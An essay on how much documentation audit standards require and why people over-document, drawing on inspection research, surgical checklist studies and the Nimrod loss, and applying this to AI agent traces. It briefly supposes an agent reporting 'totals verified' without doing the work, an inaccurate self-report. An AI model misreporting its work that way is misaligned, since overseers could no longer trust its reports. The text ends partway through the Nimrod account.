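# The costs of exhaustive documentation, from audit files to AI agent traces

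## What must an audit file show, and what would the same test ask of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Suppose a company gives an agent a year of supplier invoices and tells it to match them against the company's payments. Hours later, the agent reports that everything matches except eleven invoices, which it lists. A finance manager must decide whether to rely on that report. She did not watch the work, and redoing it would defeat the purpose of delegating it, so she has only the record to check. She can't check the work if the record is too thin, and she probably can't if it runs to thousands of pages, because she will never finish reading it.

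Ordinary software monitoring won't settle the matter for her. AAIF (the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards) points out in a guide to monitoring agents that a run can finish without an error even though the agent picked an unsuitable tool, relied on out-of-date data, or looped for ten minutes and then quit. The invoice agent, for example, might have opened last year's payment file without anything crashing.

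This problem arose with human work long before it arose with software. Financial auditors check a company's accounts and sign an opinion on them, and other people must then judge whether the auditors checked properly. The profession has detailed rules on how much of their work auditors must write down.

### Working papers and their uses

An audit file consists of working papers, which record what procedures the auditors performed, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. A typical file might hold a bank's letter confirming a balance, a list of the invoices the team tested, and a memo on why management's estimate of bad debts looks reasonable.

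The most immediate use is supervision. A senior member of the team reads a junior's papers while the audit is still going on, and can send the junior back to do more. Others can also use the papers to review the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, lists readers such as next year's team, the firm's own quality reviewers, an auditor who takes over the client, and inspectors, who check afterwards whether the work met the standard.

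The file also serves as the auditor's defense. American auditors must keep it for seven years, and if someone later doubts that they carried out a procedure, they must show that they did. If the file has a gap, they need other persuasive evidence, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

A file that serves one of these uses well can serve another badly. A supervisor in the middle of an audit mostly needs to know which questions are still open, while a firm defending itself five years later would want almost any record it had kept.

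### The experienced-auditor test

The international rule is ISA 230, one of the International Standards on Auditing. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) is the British edition, which adds a few national requirements to the international text. Under its central paragraph, the file must be sufficient for an experienced auditor, with no previous connection to the audit, to understand:

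- the nature, timing and extent of the procedures the auditor performed;
- the results of those procedures and the evidence the auditor obtained;
- the significant matters that came up, the conclusions the auditor reached on them, and the significant professional judgments behind those conclusions.

An audit file must show what the auditor did, found and concluded. AS 1215, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, is written for the same reader and puts all of this into one clause. That clause leaves out professional judgment, but elsewhere the standard calls for more documentation when the work takes more judgment. Another clause requires that the reader be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. ISA 230 has similar requirements in a separate paragraph.

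ISA 230 defines the experienced auditor, the reader an audit file is written for, as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the applicable rules, the client's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. When the PCAOB drafted its version, some commenters argued that only a partner with many years of experience could follow everything in a file. The Board required only someone who reasonably understands auditing and has studied the industry. So the auditor writes for a competent stranger, who needs more explanation than a colleague who already knows the audit but far less than a member of the public.

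### Enough to understand, which is less than everything

ISA 230 requires "sufficient" audit documentation. Its application material, which explains the requirements, describes documenting every matter considered or every judgment made as "neither necessary nor practicable". Auditors may leave out superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking and duplicates. They also don't need a separate checklist to prove compliance when the file already contains proof. For example, a signed engagement letter shows that the client agreed to the terms.

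In one of the standard's examples, an auditor tests a sample of shipping reports from April to September, starting with report number 12345 and taking every 125th after it. To identify the sample, the working paper needs only the source, the starting point and the interval. Someone new to the audit can use these to find the same reports, so the file doesn't need copies. In *Nature, purpose, and extent of audit documentation*, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada likewise tells its staff that the file should explain how the team reached its conclusions but need not narrate every step.

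An auditor can discard drafts, but if they find information inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must document how they dealt with it. To make large files easier to navigate, ISA 230 suggests a summary of the significant matters with references to the supporting papers, and AS 1215 requires one.

### Where the American standard came from

AS 1215 dates from 2004, when it was called Auditing Standard No. 3, or AS 3. Its history starts with the destruction of documents at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In 2001, as Enron's troubles became public, Andersen instructed employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy, as Chief Justice Rehnquist later recounted for the Supreme Court. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one member said that scores of professionals and support staff had taken part in shredding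 paper and deleting computer files. A federal jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice on June 15, 2002, and the firm had stopped auditing by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act created the PCAOB and led to two different rules about records, one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, and the other from the PCAOB. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) implements a section of the Act aimed at the destruction and fabrication of evidence. It requires auditors to keep a wide range of documents, including emails, for seven years. The PCAOB's rule is AS 3. In the SEC's *Notice of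 Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004), the Board explains that the SEC's rule covers the retention of documents auditors create, while AS 3 requires them to create certain documents.

The experienced-auditor test predates the scandal's aftermath. The Board adapted it from the rules for government audits, where staff of the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, had long reviewed audits they took no part in. The GAO welcomed the adaptation in a comment letter, *PCAOB Rulemaking Docket Matter No. 012* (2004).

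Other commenters warned that an unqualified duty to document would increase the volume of the files without improving them, and that writing down everything an auditor did could be counterproductive. The Board conceded that auditors need not document each conversation or interim conclusion. It also dropped a proposal, modeled on California law, to presume that work without a record had not happened. But it refused to add a sentence leaving the quantity of documentation to the auditor's professional judgment, and it still required persuasive other evidence wherever the file falls short. This seems to make it riskier for an auditor to leave out a document, which can become a violation, than to include an unnecessary one, which rarely will.

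### Agents, traces and reports

Auditing bodies have started to address AI, but mostly as a tool that auditors use. The IAASB, which issues the international auditing standards, covers this use in its *Non-Authoritative Support Material*. Applying the test to an agent means asking what a competent stranger would need to understand the agent's own work.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions, picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A run can take dozens of steps, and the agent sometimes hands part of the job to other agents. The trace is the step-by-step record of a run: its inputs, the model's visible reasoning (what it writes before acting), the tool calls and their results. Engineers usually arrange a trace as a tree, with the run at the top and the model calls and tool calls underneath. The agent report is a separate account of the work that the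 agent writes for a person. In the invoice case, the agent report is the message listing eleven exceptions.

AAIF gives a sample record of one tool call, in which an agent searches for issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. It contains:

- identifiers for the run, for this step and for its parent step, which let software place it in the tree;
- the tool's name and its arguments, here the search terms, which the software has blanked out to protect sensitive data;
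- the outcome, with a status of "ok", a duration of 1,247 milliseconds and a short summary: ten issues returned, three of them open;
- the usage, 412 tokens in and 88 out, at an estimated cost of $0.0021. A token is the unit of text that language models read, write and are billed for, about three quarters of an English word.

By the experienced-auditor test, this entry does fairly well at showing what the agent did and what came back, although the blanked-out search terms hide the extent of the search. It records no conclusions or judgments. A stranger could not learn from it why the agent searched for issues, or whether ten results should have looked suspiciously few. The visible reasoning in the preceding model call may help, if someone kept it. "Ok" means only that the tool answered. Several hundred entries like this would document the procedures in great detail, but nothing would mark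 where any important judgment was made.

An agent's report can highlight those judgments, but its weakness is that it is the agent's own account. AAIF advises teams to generate the summary of a run from the trace, not from the model's account of what it did. ISA 230 similarly allows auditors to use a spoken explanation to clarify what is in the file, but not to replace it.

### Three things "document everything" can mean

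A full-trace requirement obliges whoever runs an AI agent to record every step of its run. People who call for one often also want something stronger, and the costs of the two fall in quite different places.

Recording everything is a job for the software around the agent. This passive logging uses none of the agent's tokens and captures events as they happen, whereas ISA 230 warns that audit papers written up later are likely to be less accurate. Port of Context, a company whose agent kept failing partway through its runs, found the cause only when someone counted tokens. The agent had been pulling in so much raw text that it hit a usage limit. Logs do take up storage, and AAIF advises against keeping the full text of every prompt and answer by default because doing so creates privacy and security problems. Even the SEC's retention rule, the closest equivalent in auditing, generally allows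 drafts and duplicates to be discarded unless they contradict the auditor's final conclusions on something significant.

Explaining everything puts the burden on the agent, which must spend tokens and time writing each rationale for the record. Adding a paragraph about the agent's motives does not make the log entry for a tool call more accurate. AS 3 is the closer parallel here because it requires auditors to write text that would not otherwise exist, but it covers only procedures, evidence and final conclusions.

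Reading everything takes up a person's time. Audit supervisors must review the file, and ISA 230 requires a record of who reviewed what work and when, but not a sign-off on each working paper. For agents, AAIF would send a person only the runs that deserve attention, such as runs that were expensive, changed something outside the system or skipped a verification step.

A company can adopt any of these without the others. It could log every step of the invoice run, require a written rationale only where the agent accepted a match despite a difference in the amounts, and have the manager read those rationales along with the eleven exceptions. A trace can be worth keeping even if nobody could read all of it, but cheap storage doesn't justify making the agent explain every click.

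## Why do people write down more than their readers need?

Under ISA 230, auditors need not document every matter they considered, but auditors say they put more in their files than the work requires. Much of the excess is defensive documentation, which people write mainly to protect themselves from blame, not to help a reader decide. This can be sensible for the writer, who takes the blame for a gap while someone else spends the time reading.

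### The writer's sum

Suppose an auditor is deciding whether to add one more item to the file. She knows roughly the cost of writing it, c. She also considers the chance, p, that someone will hold its absence against her, and the penalty, L, she would face if they did. She writes the item whenever c < p × L.

To use invented figures, suppose an item costs an auditor $10 to write, and leaving it out carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $50, so writing the item saves her $40 on average. If three reviewers each spend $5 worth of time reading it and learn nothing, they lose $15 between them, but she doesn't count that loss. She would keep writing such items until the chance of a penalty fell below one in 500. A file with 400 of them would cost $4,000 to write and $6,000 to read.

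Because the sum ignores usefulness, it can also lead people to write too little. Without any penalty, the auditor might leave out an item that would save each reviewer an hour, since she would do the writing and they would get the benefit. Penalties for gaps correct that, and regulators understandably wanted them after Andersen's shredding. But there is hardly any penalty for clutter, so auditors can end up writing too much.

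The manager who decides what an AI agent must write down has a career to protect, even though the agent does not. She faces the same calculation, but c is much smaller because having the agent draft text costs very little.

### Checkers with something to lose

The sum treats the chance and the penalty as given. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), described how more and more people came to face them. He wrote of an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, which added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones. He traced the growth to political demands, and it meant that many more people had to show their work to a checker.

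People who check others' work also worry about risks to themselves. In a 2004 lecture, *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power distinguished an audit's primary risk, that the company's accounts are materially wrong, from its secondary risk, that the auditor loses money or reputation over the errors. He argued that professions, insurers and governments were all spending more effort on secondary risks. In one of his examples, universities grew more careful about what they wrote in student references, so the references became blander, and employers began paying consultants to find the information that references no longer included.

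Power didn't fault individuals for avoiding blame, which he called "completely rational". He worried about the total effect of everyone doing it, and he saw that no firm or professional body had a reason to stop first.

Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), tries to explain why people go on expanding their records even when they think the records are poor. It focuses on the audit trail, the chain of records that lets a checker trace a reported result back to the documents behind it. Power illustrates this with a story he calls "stylized but not entirely fictional". A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him manage his company better. She is pleased and thinks little more of it. Then her university has to report on the effects of its research outside academia, and her dean presses her for a case study. She finds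 the exercise crude, but the email is good evidence, so she uses it.

Her case study gets the highest score. The dean congratulates her and collects a bonus, and colleagues start coming to her for advice. Eventually she goes looking for such emails and edits her collection to stand up to an inspection.

In Power's model, the researcher at first resists record-keeping because the record leaves out most of what she values in her work. But it also attracts her, because it gives her a simple picture of how she is doing, which the people around her treat as fact. With each round of record-keeping, her resistance weakens and the attraction grows, until she produces records unprompted and helps to spread the practice.

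Power proposes that people who expect blame welcome record-keeping from the outset and make their records more elaborate than the rules require. He points to the aftermath of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when companies and their advisers documented internal controls (the checks a company runs on its own bookkeeping) far beyond the formal requirements. Risk managers and compliance officers also add to the documentation, because they gain influence from the reporting systems they build.

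The two explanations lead to different predictions if penalties shrink. An auditor who only weighs penalties should then write less, but one who has come to see record-keeping as part of her job may keep thick files for years. Power had already taken the second view of liability law in 2004. He doubted that the law was the main cause of defensive habits and expected reform to reduce them only slightly.

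Power's audit-trail model remains a set of propositions for others to test, and the researcher with the email only illustrates it. His 2004 lecture began from what he called an impressionistic look through 20 years of back issues of two accountancy magazines. In *The artefacts of risk management* (2016), an article for an LSE magazine, he wrote that many studies find people building defensible audit trails that may increase overall risk. But he said the strength of the effect needed empirical study, and he wanted research to go beyond general assertions about blame avoidance. In the 2019 paper he concedes that his original thesis lacked an explicit account of how the process works inside organisations. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) presents the model as an answer to his critics and a possible research agenda.

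Power has also softened his criticism, and his 2019 model treats the familiar complaints about auditing as one side of a trade-off. In this model, audit trails are not harmful in themselves, because they can make visible a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. Many organisations say they care about sustainability, for instance, but a manager can't do much about it until someone has recorded something relevant.

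### What a gap costs

For American auditors, both the chance of inspection and the possible penalty are significant. Lori Shefchik Bhaskar estimates in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* (2019) that the PCAOB inspected the audits of about 9% of American public companies in 2018. She gives the maximum fine as $100,000 a person for unintentional negligence and $750,000 for intentional acts. Career worries probably matter to more people. Bhaskar cites a 2013 survey by Houston and Stefaniak of 107 partners at large accounting firms who had each been through at least one inspection. Partners reported that bad results hurt their pay, promotion and reputation, and most tried to guess in advance which of their audits the inspectors would choose. Several partners and practice leaders at one of the four largest accounting firms illicitly obtained confidential information about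 planned inspections, and prosecutors brought criminal cases.

A rule that requires a document can itself make it riskier to leave that document out. McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* by asking law students, who stood in for legal professionals, to judge a failed audit. The experiment focused on one procedure, in which the auditor investigates evidence that doesn't fit with the rest, and on whether the rules required a record of it.

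When the rules required no record, students rated the audit more highly and held the auditor less responsible for the failure if the auditor had done the work, and documentation made no significant difference. When the rules required a record, as AS 3 does, the auditor got that credit only if the work was documented. So an auditor who did the work but didn't write it down was worse off under the rule. McNellis and colleagues note that one of the PCAOB's main aims in writing AS 3 was to reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits.

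An earlier experiment, also with law students, complicates this. *The Impact of Inconsistent Evidence Documentation on Third-Party Perceptions of Audit Quality* (McNellis, 2011) found that documentation raised the students' opinion of the audit, mostly when AS 3 applied. Students who thought better of the audit also blamed the auditor less, but documentation had no direct effect on blame. When the students assessed damages, having pursued the inconsistent evidence at all helped the auditor most.

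Both experiments used students and a hypothetical case. They also concern a document that most readers would want, since an auditor who found contradictory evidence ought to explain how they dealt with it. The experiments support the idea that auditors are penalized for gaps, but they can't show that auditors respond by writing things nobody needs.

### What auditors report

The most direct testimony on that point comes from *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019), which draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews collected between 2012 and 2017. Auditors of different ranks and firms were asked how they prepared for inspections and coped with the results. They described inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury, and passing mattered so much that firms had begun to manage the impression they made. The paper classes some of the resulting habits as "functionally stupid", including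 excessive documentation and a loss of critical thinking through box-ticking, which means confirming that a required item is present without judging its quality.

Some respondents thought the emphasis on process had made people better auditors but worse accountants, who gave less attention to the technical questions that determine whether a figure is right. Others worried that the stress would drive talented people out of the profession.

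This is good evidence of how auditors experience inspections, but weaker evidence of how much unnecessary material their files contain. Auditors have reasons to resent inspectors, and they may call a document excessive when a reader would find it useful. The study did not measure files before and after an inspection, or ask independent readers which pages they could do without.

Similar complaints appear in the *SME Audit Market Study* (2026) by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which looked at audits of small and medium-sized companies. Many smaller audit firms believed that regulators expected more work than these audits might need. Some people the FRC consulted felt that supervision put compliance and exhaustive documentation ahead of the auditor's judgment. A common view was that inspectors worked from checklists, which could lead them to minor points with little bearing on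 audit quality.

The study had more than 500 participants, but that number gives little support to the complaint about documentation. The second phase included a telephone survey of 400 companies that buy audits, with 30 follow-up interviews. The views on inspection came mainly from audit firms, along with a professional body and a supplier of audit methods, through written responses, roundtables and meetings. The FRC reports the complaint as a perception and does not count surplus pages.

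Still, some details closely fit the writer's calculation. The FRC had drafted guidance to help auditors scale down their work, and firms warned that smaller practices might not use it for fear of penalties if inspectors disagreed with their approach. Some asked the FRC to make sure that inspectors didn't treat the guidance as a new set of expectations. An auditor who is allowed to write less will still write more if she isn't sure that the inspector will follow the same guidance.

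The study also suggests that individual auditors may not be the ones deciding how much to write down. Some small firms rely heavily on outside suppliers to turn the auditing standards into forms and procedures. A supplier serves many firms, so it would presumably rather include a form that most of them don't need than leave out one that an inspector might look for, and every customer then fills in the extra form.

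### Pressure beyond the money

Bhaskar's experiment addresses another part of the problem, how the threat of inspection affects people's attention. It did not test documentation. In the experiment, 105 undergraduates played "verifiers" in a computer game with the incentives of an audit market, and Bhaskar analysed the results of the 96 who understood the penalties. In each of 20 rounds, a verifier checked two assets, one with a 20% chance of being worth less than its seller claimed and one with a 40% chance. These represented a lower-risk and a higher-risk client.

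Verifiers divided a limited budget of effort between the two. More effort cost more but gave a more reliable signal of the asset's value. They then reported the value as high or low. Reporting a low value cost them 500 units of game money for disagreeing with the seller. Reporting a low-value asset as high cost them 6,000 units if someone detected the mistake, which happened half the time.

About half the participants also faced inspections, with a 50% chance of one in each round. Inspectors chose the higher-risk asset 95% of the time and penalised low effort even when the report was right. The fines were small, at most 150 units on top of a 150-unit charge for the inspection, but participants knew that the experimenter would announce everyone's penalties to the room at the end.

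The table gives the raw averages. A decision counts as poor if the participant reported a high value after receiving a signal that the value was low, even though participants knew such signals were 90% accurate.

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the lower-risk client (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Effort on the higher-risk client (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Poor decisions, lower-risk client | 8.8% | 14.2% |
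| Poor decisions, higher-risk client | 10.3% | 6.0% |

Inspections raised effort where participants expected the inspector to look. Effort on the lower-risk client didn't change significantly, but participants made more poor decisions about it. This last result is the least certain, because the increase fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.064), although a smaller preliminary study with 44 participants found a larger increase. Bhaskar's statistical model links the poor decisions to anxiety. Participants who felt more at risk from inspections were more nervous, and nervous participants made more poor decisions about the lower-risk client. A further study suggests that inspections worsen decisions mainly when auditors are short of time and staff.

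Bhaskar set the fines so low that, even with inspections, the most profitable choice was an effort of 3 on each client. Participants who knew that an inspector might come still put more effort than that into the higher-risk client. The L in the writer's sum therefore seems too small if it counts only money. It should also include the embarrassment of hearing one's failures read out, and perhaps nervousness. If the same holds for documentation, auditors will write even more than a calculation of fines and lost bonuses would predict. This extrapolates from students playing a game about effort, but it fits with what Westermann and colleagues heard from working auditors.

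### The case for writing it down

The auditors who complained to Westermann and colleagues also said that inspections had improved audits. Bhaskar lists studies that associate PCAOB inspections with better financial reporting, better audits of internal controls and the departure of weak auditors from the market. These are mostly associations, and they concern inspections as a whole, so some part of the process other than documentation might explain the improvements. They still make it hard to argue that all the extra work was waste, and some of what auditors resent documenting may be work they would otherwise have skipped.

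Records can also protect an auditor who did the job properly. Eckstein (2025), giving a lawyer's view in *Audit documentation*, warns that people judging a claim may presume that undocumented work never happened, even though the PCAOB declined to do so. She adds that explanations given afterwards are worth much less than notes made at the time. A claim can take hundreds or even thousands of hours, usually from a senior member of the firm, and can raise insurance premiums for years. Eckstein sells risk advice and training to such firms, so she has an interest in taking the danger seriously. But the law-student experiments suggest that she is right about how outsiders judge missing records.

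In her list of common failings, Eckstein doesn't call for more documentation across the board. She criticises auditors who roll last year's planning papers forward without showing that they considered what had changed. She also finds that often the only evidence on a file is what the client supplied, with nothing on what the audit team made of it. Such a file can be long and still leave its author open to criticism. An auditor who took her advice seriously might copy less and explain more, although a nervous one could easily keep copying and add the explanations too.

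The British regulator, the FRC, also disputes the part of the complaint that says its auditing standards cannot be scaled down for small companies, and it published Practice Note 28 to show auditors how to do it. Its survey gives some support to the existing system, since 82% of the companies thought audit regulation was necessary for confidence in their accounts and most considered their fees fair. But about half also thought the legal requirements led to excessive costs.

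The FRC is probably right about the standards, given what ISA 230 lets auditors leave out. But the chance of a penalty depends on who inspects the file, and the FRC largely accepts the criticism on this point. It found that the supervisory framework may discourage some auditors from taking a more proportionate approach. It plans a working group with the professional bodies that inspect most of these audits, and wants Practice Note 28 built into their inspection methods by the end of 2026. If that works, auditors should have less reason to write for the inspector.

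### What does an inspection score measure?

If firms write partly to satisfy inspectors, a good inspection result might reflect better audits or only better files. This is now in dispute in the United States. On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its latest reports on the largest firms. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, examined them in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He used the most common score, the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four together, this share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspection cycles, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

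Kramer estimates a one in 14,000 chance that a drop as large as the Big Four's latest would occur at random. Continued improvement at the earlier pace would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, so he doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. He suspects that the regulator, the PCAOB, became more lenient. The SEC, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports all had the same date the year before, but this time their dates were spread over nine weeks. Kramer thinks firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the staff had proposed.

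He admits that this means "piling one speculation on top of another", because the law keeps the process confidential, but he thinks a sudden transformation at all four firms is even more speculative. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gives good reasons to ask questions but no direct evidence that anyone removed a finding.

Westermann and colleagues' interviews suggest that firms may also have become better at producing files that pass inspection. That alone would hardly explain such a large drop in one year, but it could explain part of the longer decline. Inspectors would have trouble spotting it because they mostly can't redo the audit, so they judge it from what the auditors recorded and can explain. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, they choose audits largely by risk, concentrate on the high-risk areas and review the working papers. They can talk to the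 auditors, but the PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* notes that they have no direct access to the company's management or its underlying books.

Most deficiencies also don't mean that the accounts were wrong. Older research that Bhaskar cites found that only about 5% of them affected the auditor's conclusions enough to lead to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. About 84% involved no misstatement and arose, for example, because auditors had not documented or evaluated their work sufficiently. These failures are still worth finding, since an auditor who signs without enough evidence may be right only by luck. But a score built from deficiencies measures how well the firm can show that it followed the standards, in a sample of its riskier audits, as judged by the regulator at the time.

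Restatements offer a partial check on the 2025 scores. If the Big Four are auditing better, their clients should eventually have fewer errors to correct. There is no reason to expect fewer errors if the firms have only improved their files or the regulator has only lowered its demands. Errors can take years to surface, so the scores will be hard to judge for some time.

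## When do checklists improve work, and when do they replace it?

Surgery is a better place than auditing to find out whether required checks improve the work or only the paperwork, because a hospital usually learns within weeks whether a patient survived an operation. The best-studied example is the surgical safety checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008.

### The surgical checklist

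The WHO list has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has a known allergy or whether the count of sponges and needles is complete. Others are meant to make people talk, so team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes the critical steps and how much blood the patient may lose.

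In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The improvement remained statistically significant whichever hospital the researchers left out of the analysis.

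It's less clear how the checklist did this. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including whether patients got antibiotics in the hour before the incision. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is easy to explain. But another hospital had already performed all six steps for 94% of its patients, and that figure did not change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the conversations helped, or staff took more care because they knew about the study, and some of the drop may have been luck.

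The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues didn't randomly assign the checklist to operating rooms because they thought staff would carry the new habits from one room to the next. Instead, they compared each hospital's results before and after it introduced the checklist, and kept the study under a year so that other improvements in surgery would have little time to affect the result.

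### What happened in Ontario

Governments adopted surgical checklists quickly. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide program within weeks, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

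Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the WHO list, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small to tell whether a 9% drop in deaths was real. For instance, about a fifth of the operations were eye surgeries, which very few patients die from. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that low statistical power could not explain why they did not find the large effects reported in earlier studies.

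I think both points hold, because they concern effects of different sizes.

The study's margin of error ran from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out anything like a halving of deaths across Ontario, but it is consistent with the 9% drop, which would have meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients treated after adoption. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their risks before the checklist were already about as low as those that earlier studies reached with it, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a U.S. government agency. The checklist may therefore do little once risk falls below some threshold.

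Gawande also objected that many teams were probably not using the list. Ontario required no team training, and he compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether patients took the drug. He wrote that when British hospitals reported almost universal adoption, observers found staff following the critical elements in only 9% of cases. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special program or training to introduce the list, but nobody observed how their teams used it.

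Urbach and colleagues, replying to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), complained that few people had considered the simpler explanation that the list was never as effective as the early studies suggested. Staff most often skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only patients with a completed list will make it look more effective than it is. This is a good objection to some of the research, but not to Haynes and colleagues' study, which counted patients whether or not the team had completed every step.

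### Later evidence

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). They randomized the order in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist, so that those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

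Urbach and another surgeon, Justin Dimick, criticized this trial in a 2019 BMJ debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* They objected that the main comparison left out operations in which staff had not completed the list. This matters little, because complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points with those operations included, compared with 8.4 without them. Their complaint about blinding is harder to answer, because the surgeons and ward doctors who recorded complications knew about the checklist, even if nobody had told them which results the researchers would measure.

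Haynes and Gawande, on the other side of the debate, pointed to places that had put more effort into introducing the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a program of coaching and team training, but not at other hospitals in the state. Urbach and Dimick replied that hospitals able to complete such a program differ from the rest in many ways. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety program that emphasized the checklist. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who had no operation, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation, although the program included more than a checklist.

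Reviews of the research haven't settled the argument. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, states its main finding in its title. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of the meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), found that they agreed on lower rates of death and complications, but rated confidence in them as critically low. The checklist probably prevents complications where teams use it properly. The evidence that it halves deaths is much weaker, and little evidence suggests that ordering hospitals to report its use achieves much.

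### Ticks without the conversation

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used video and audio of 45 gynecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital to compare what staff recorded with what they did. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. Nurses ticked off 89% of the items on average, but the video showed that teams completed 47%.

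| Item | Ticked in the record | Spoken on the video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anesthesia | 87% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews possible critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Anesthesia staff review possible critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |

The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so the gap doesn't mean that staff skipped half of the patients' care. Staff had checked the anesthesia machine, for example, but usually without mentioning it. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. Leaving a machine check unspoken may do no harm, but staff can't introduce themselves without speaking, and the record showed 43 introductions when the video showed three.

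This was one operating room, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but its direction matches the British observations. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) also found a gap between hospitals' reports that the checklist was standard practice and what observers saw.

Managers can raise completion figures without closing the gap between checklist forms and the conversations they are supposed to record. A letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit raised the completeness of the forms from 78% to 95% at a hospital in Split, Croatia, according to *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*. The conversations may have improved too, but form completeness doesn't measure that.

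The Copenhagen video is like a passive log of an AI agent's actions, and the ticks on the checklist are more like the agent's own account of its work. An agent that writes "totals verified" after each invoice has ticked a box, but the log of its tool calls would show whether it did the addition.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case, a much longer document, can fail in the same way. It sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers are supposed to look for the ways the system could kill someone, judge how likely each one is and explain what will prevent it. The Royal Air Force had one for the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had been flying for decades. The defense company BAE Systems wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

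On September 2, 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in his 2013 speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe.

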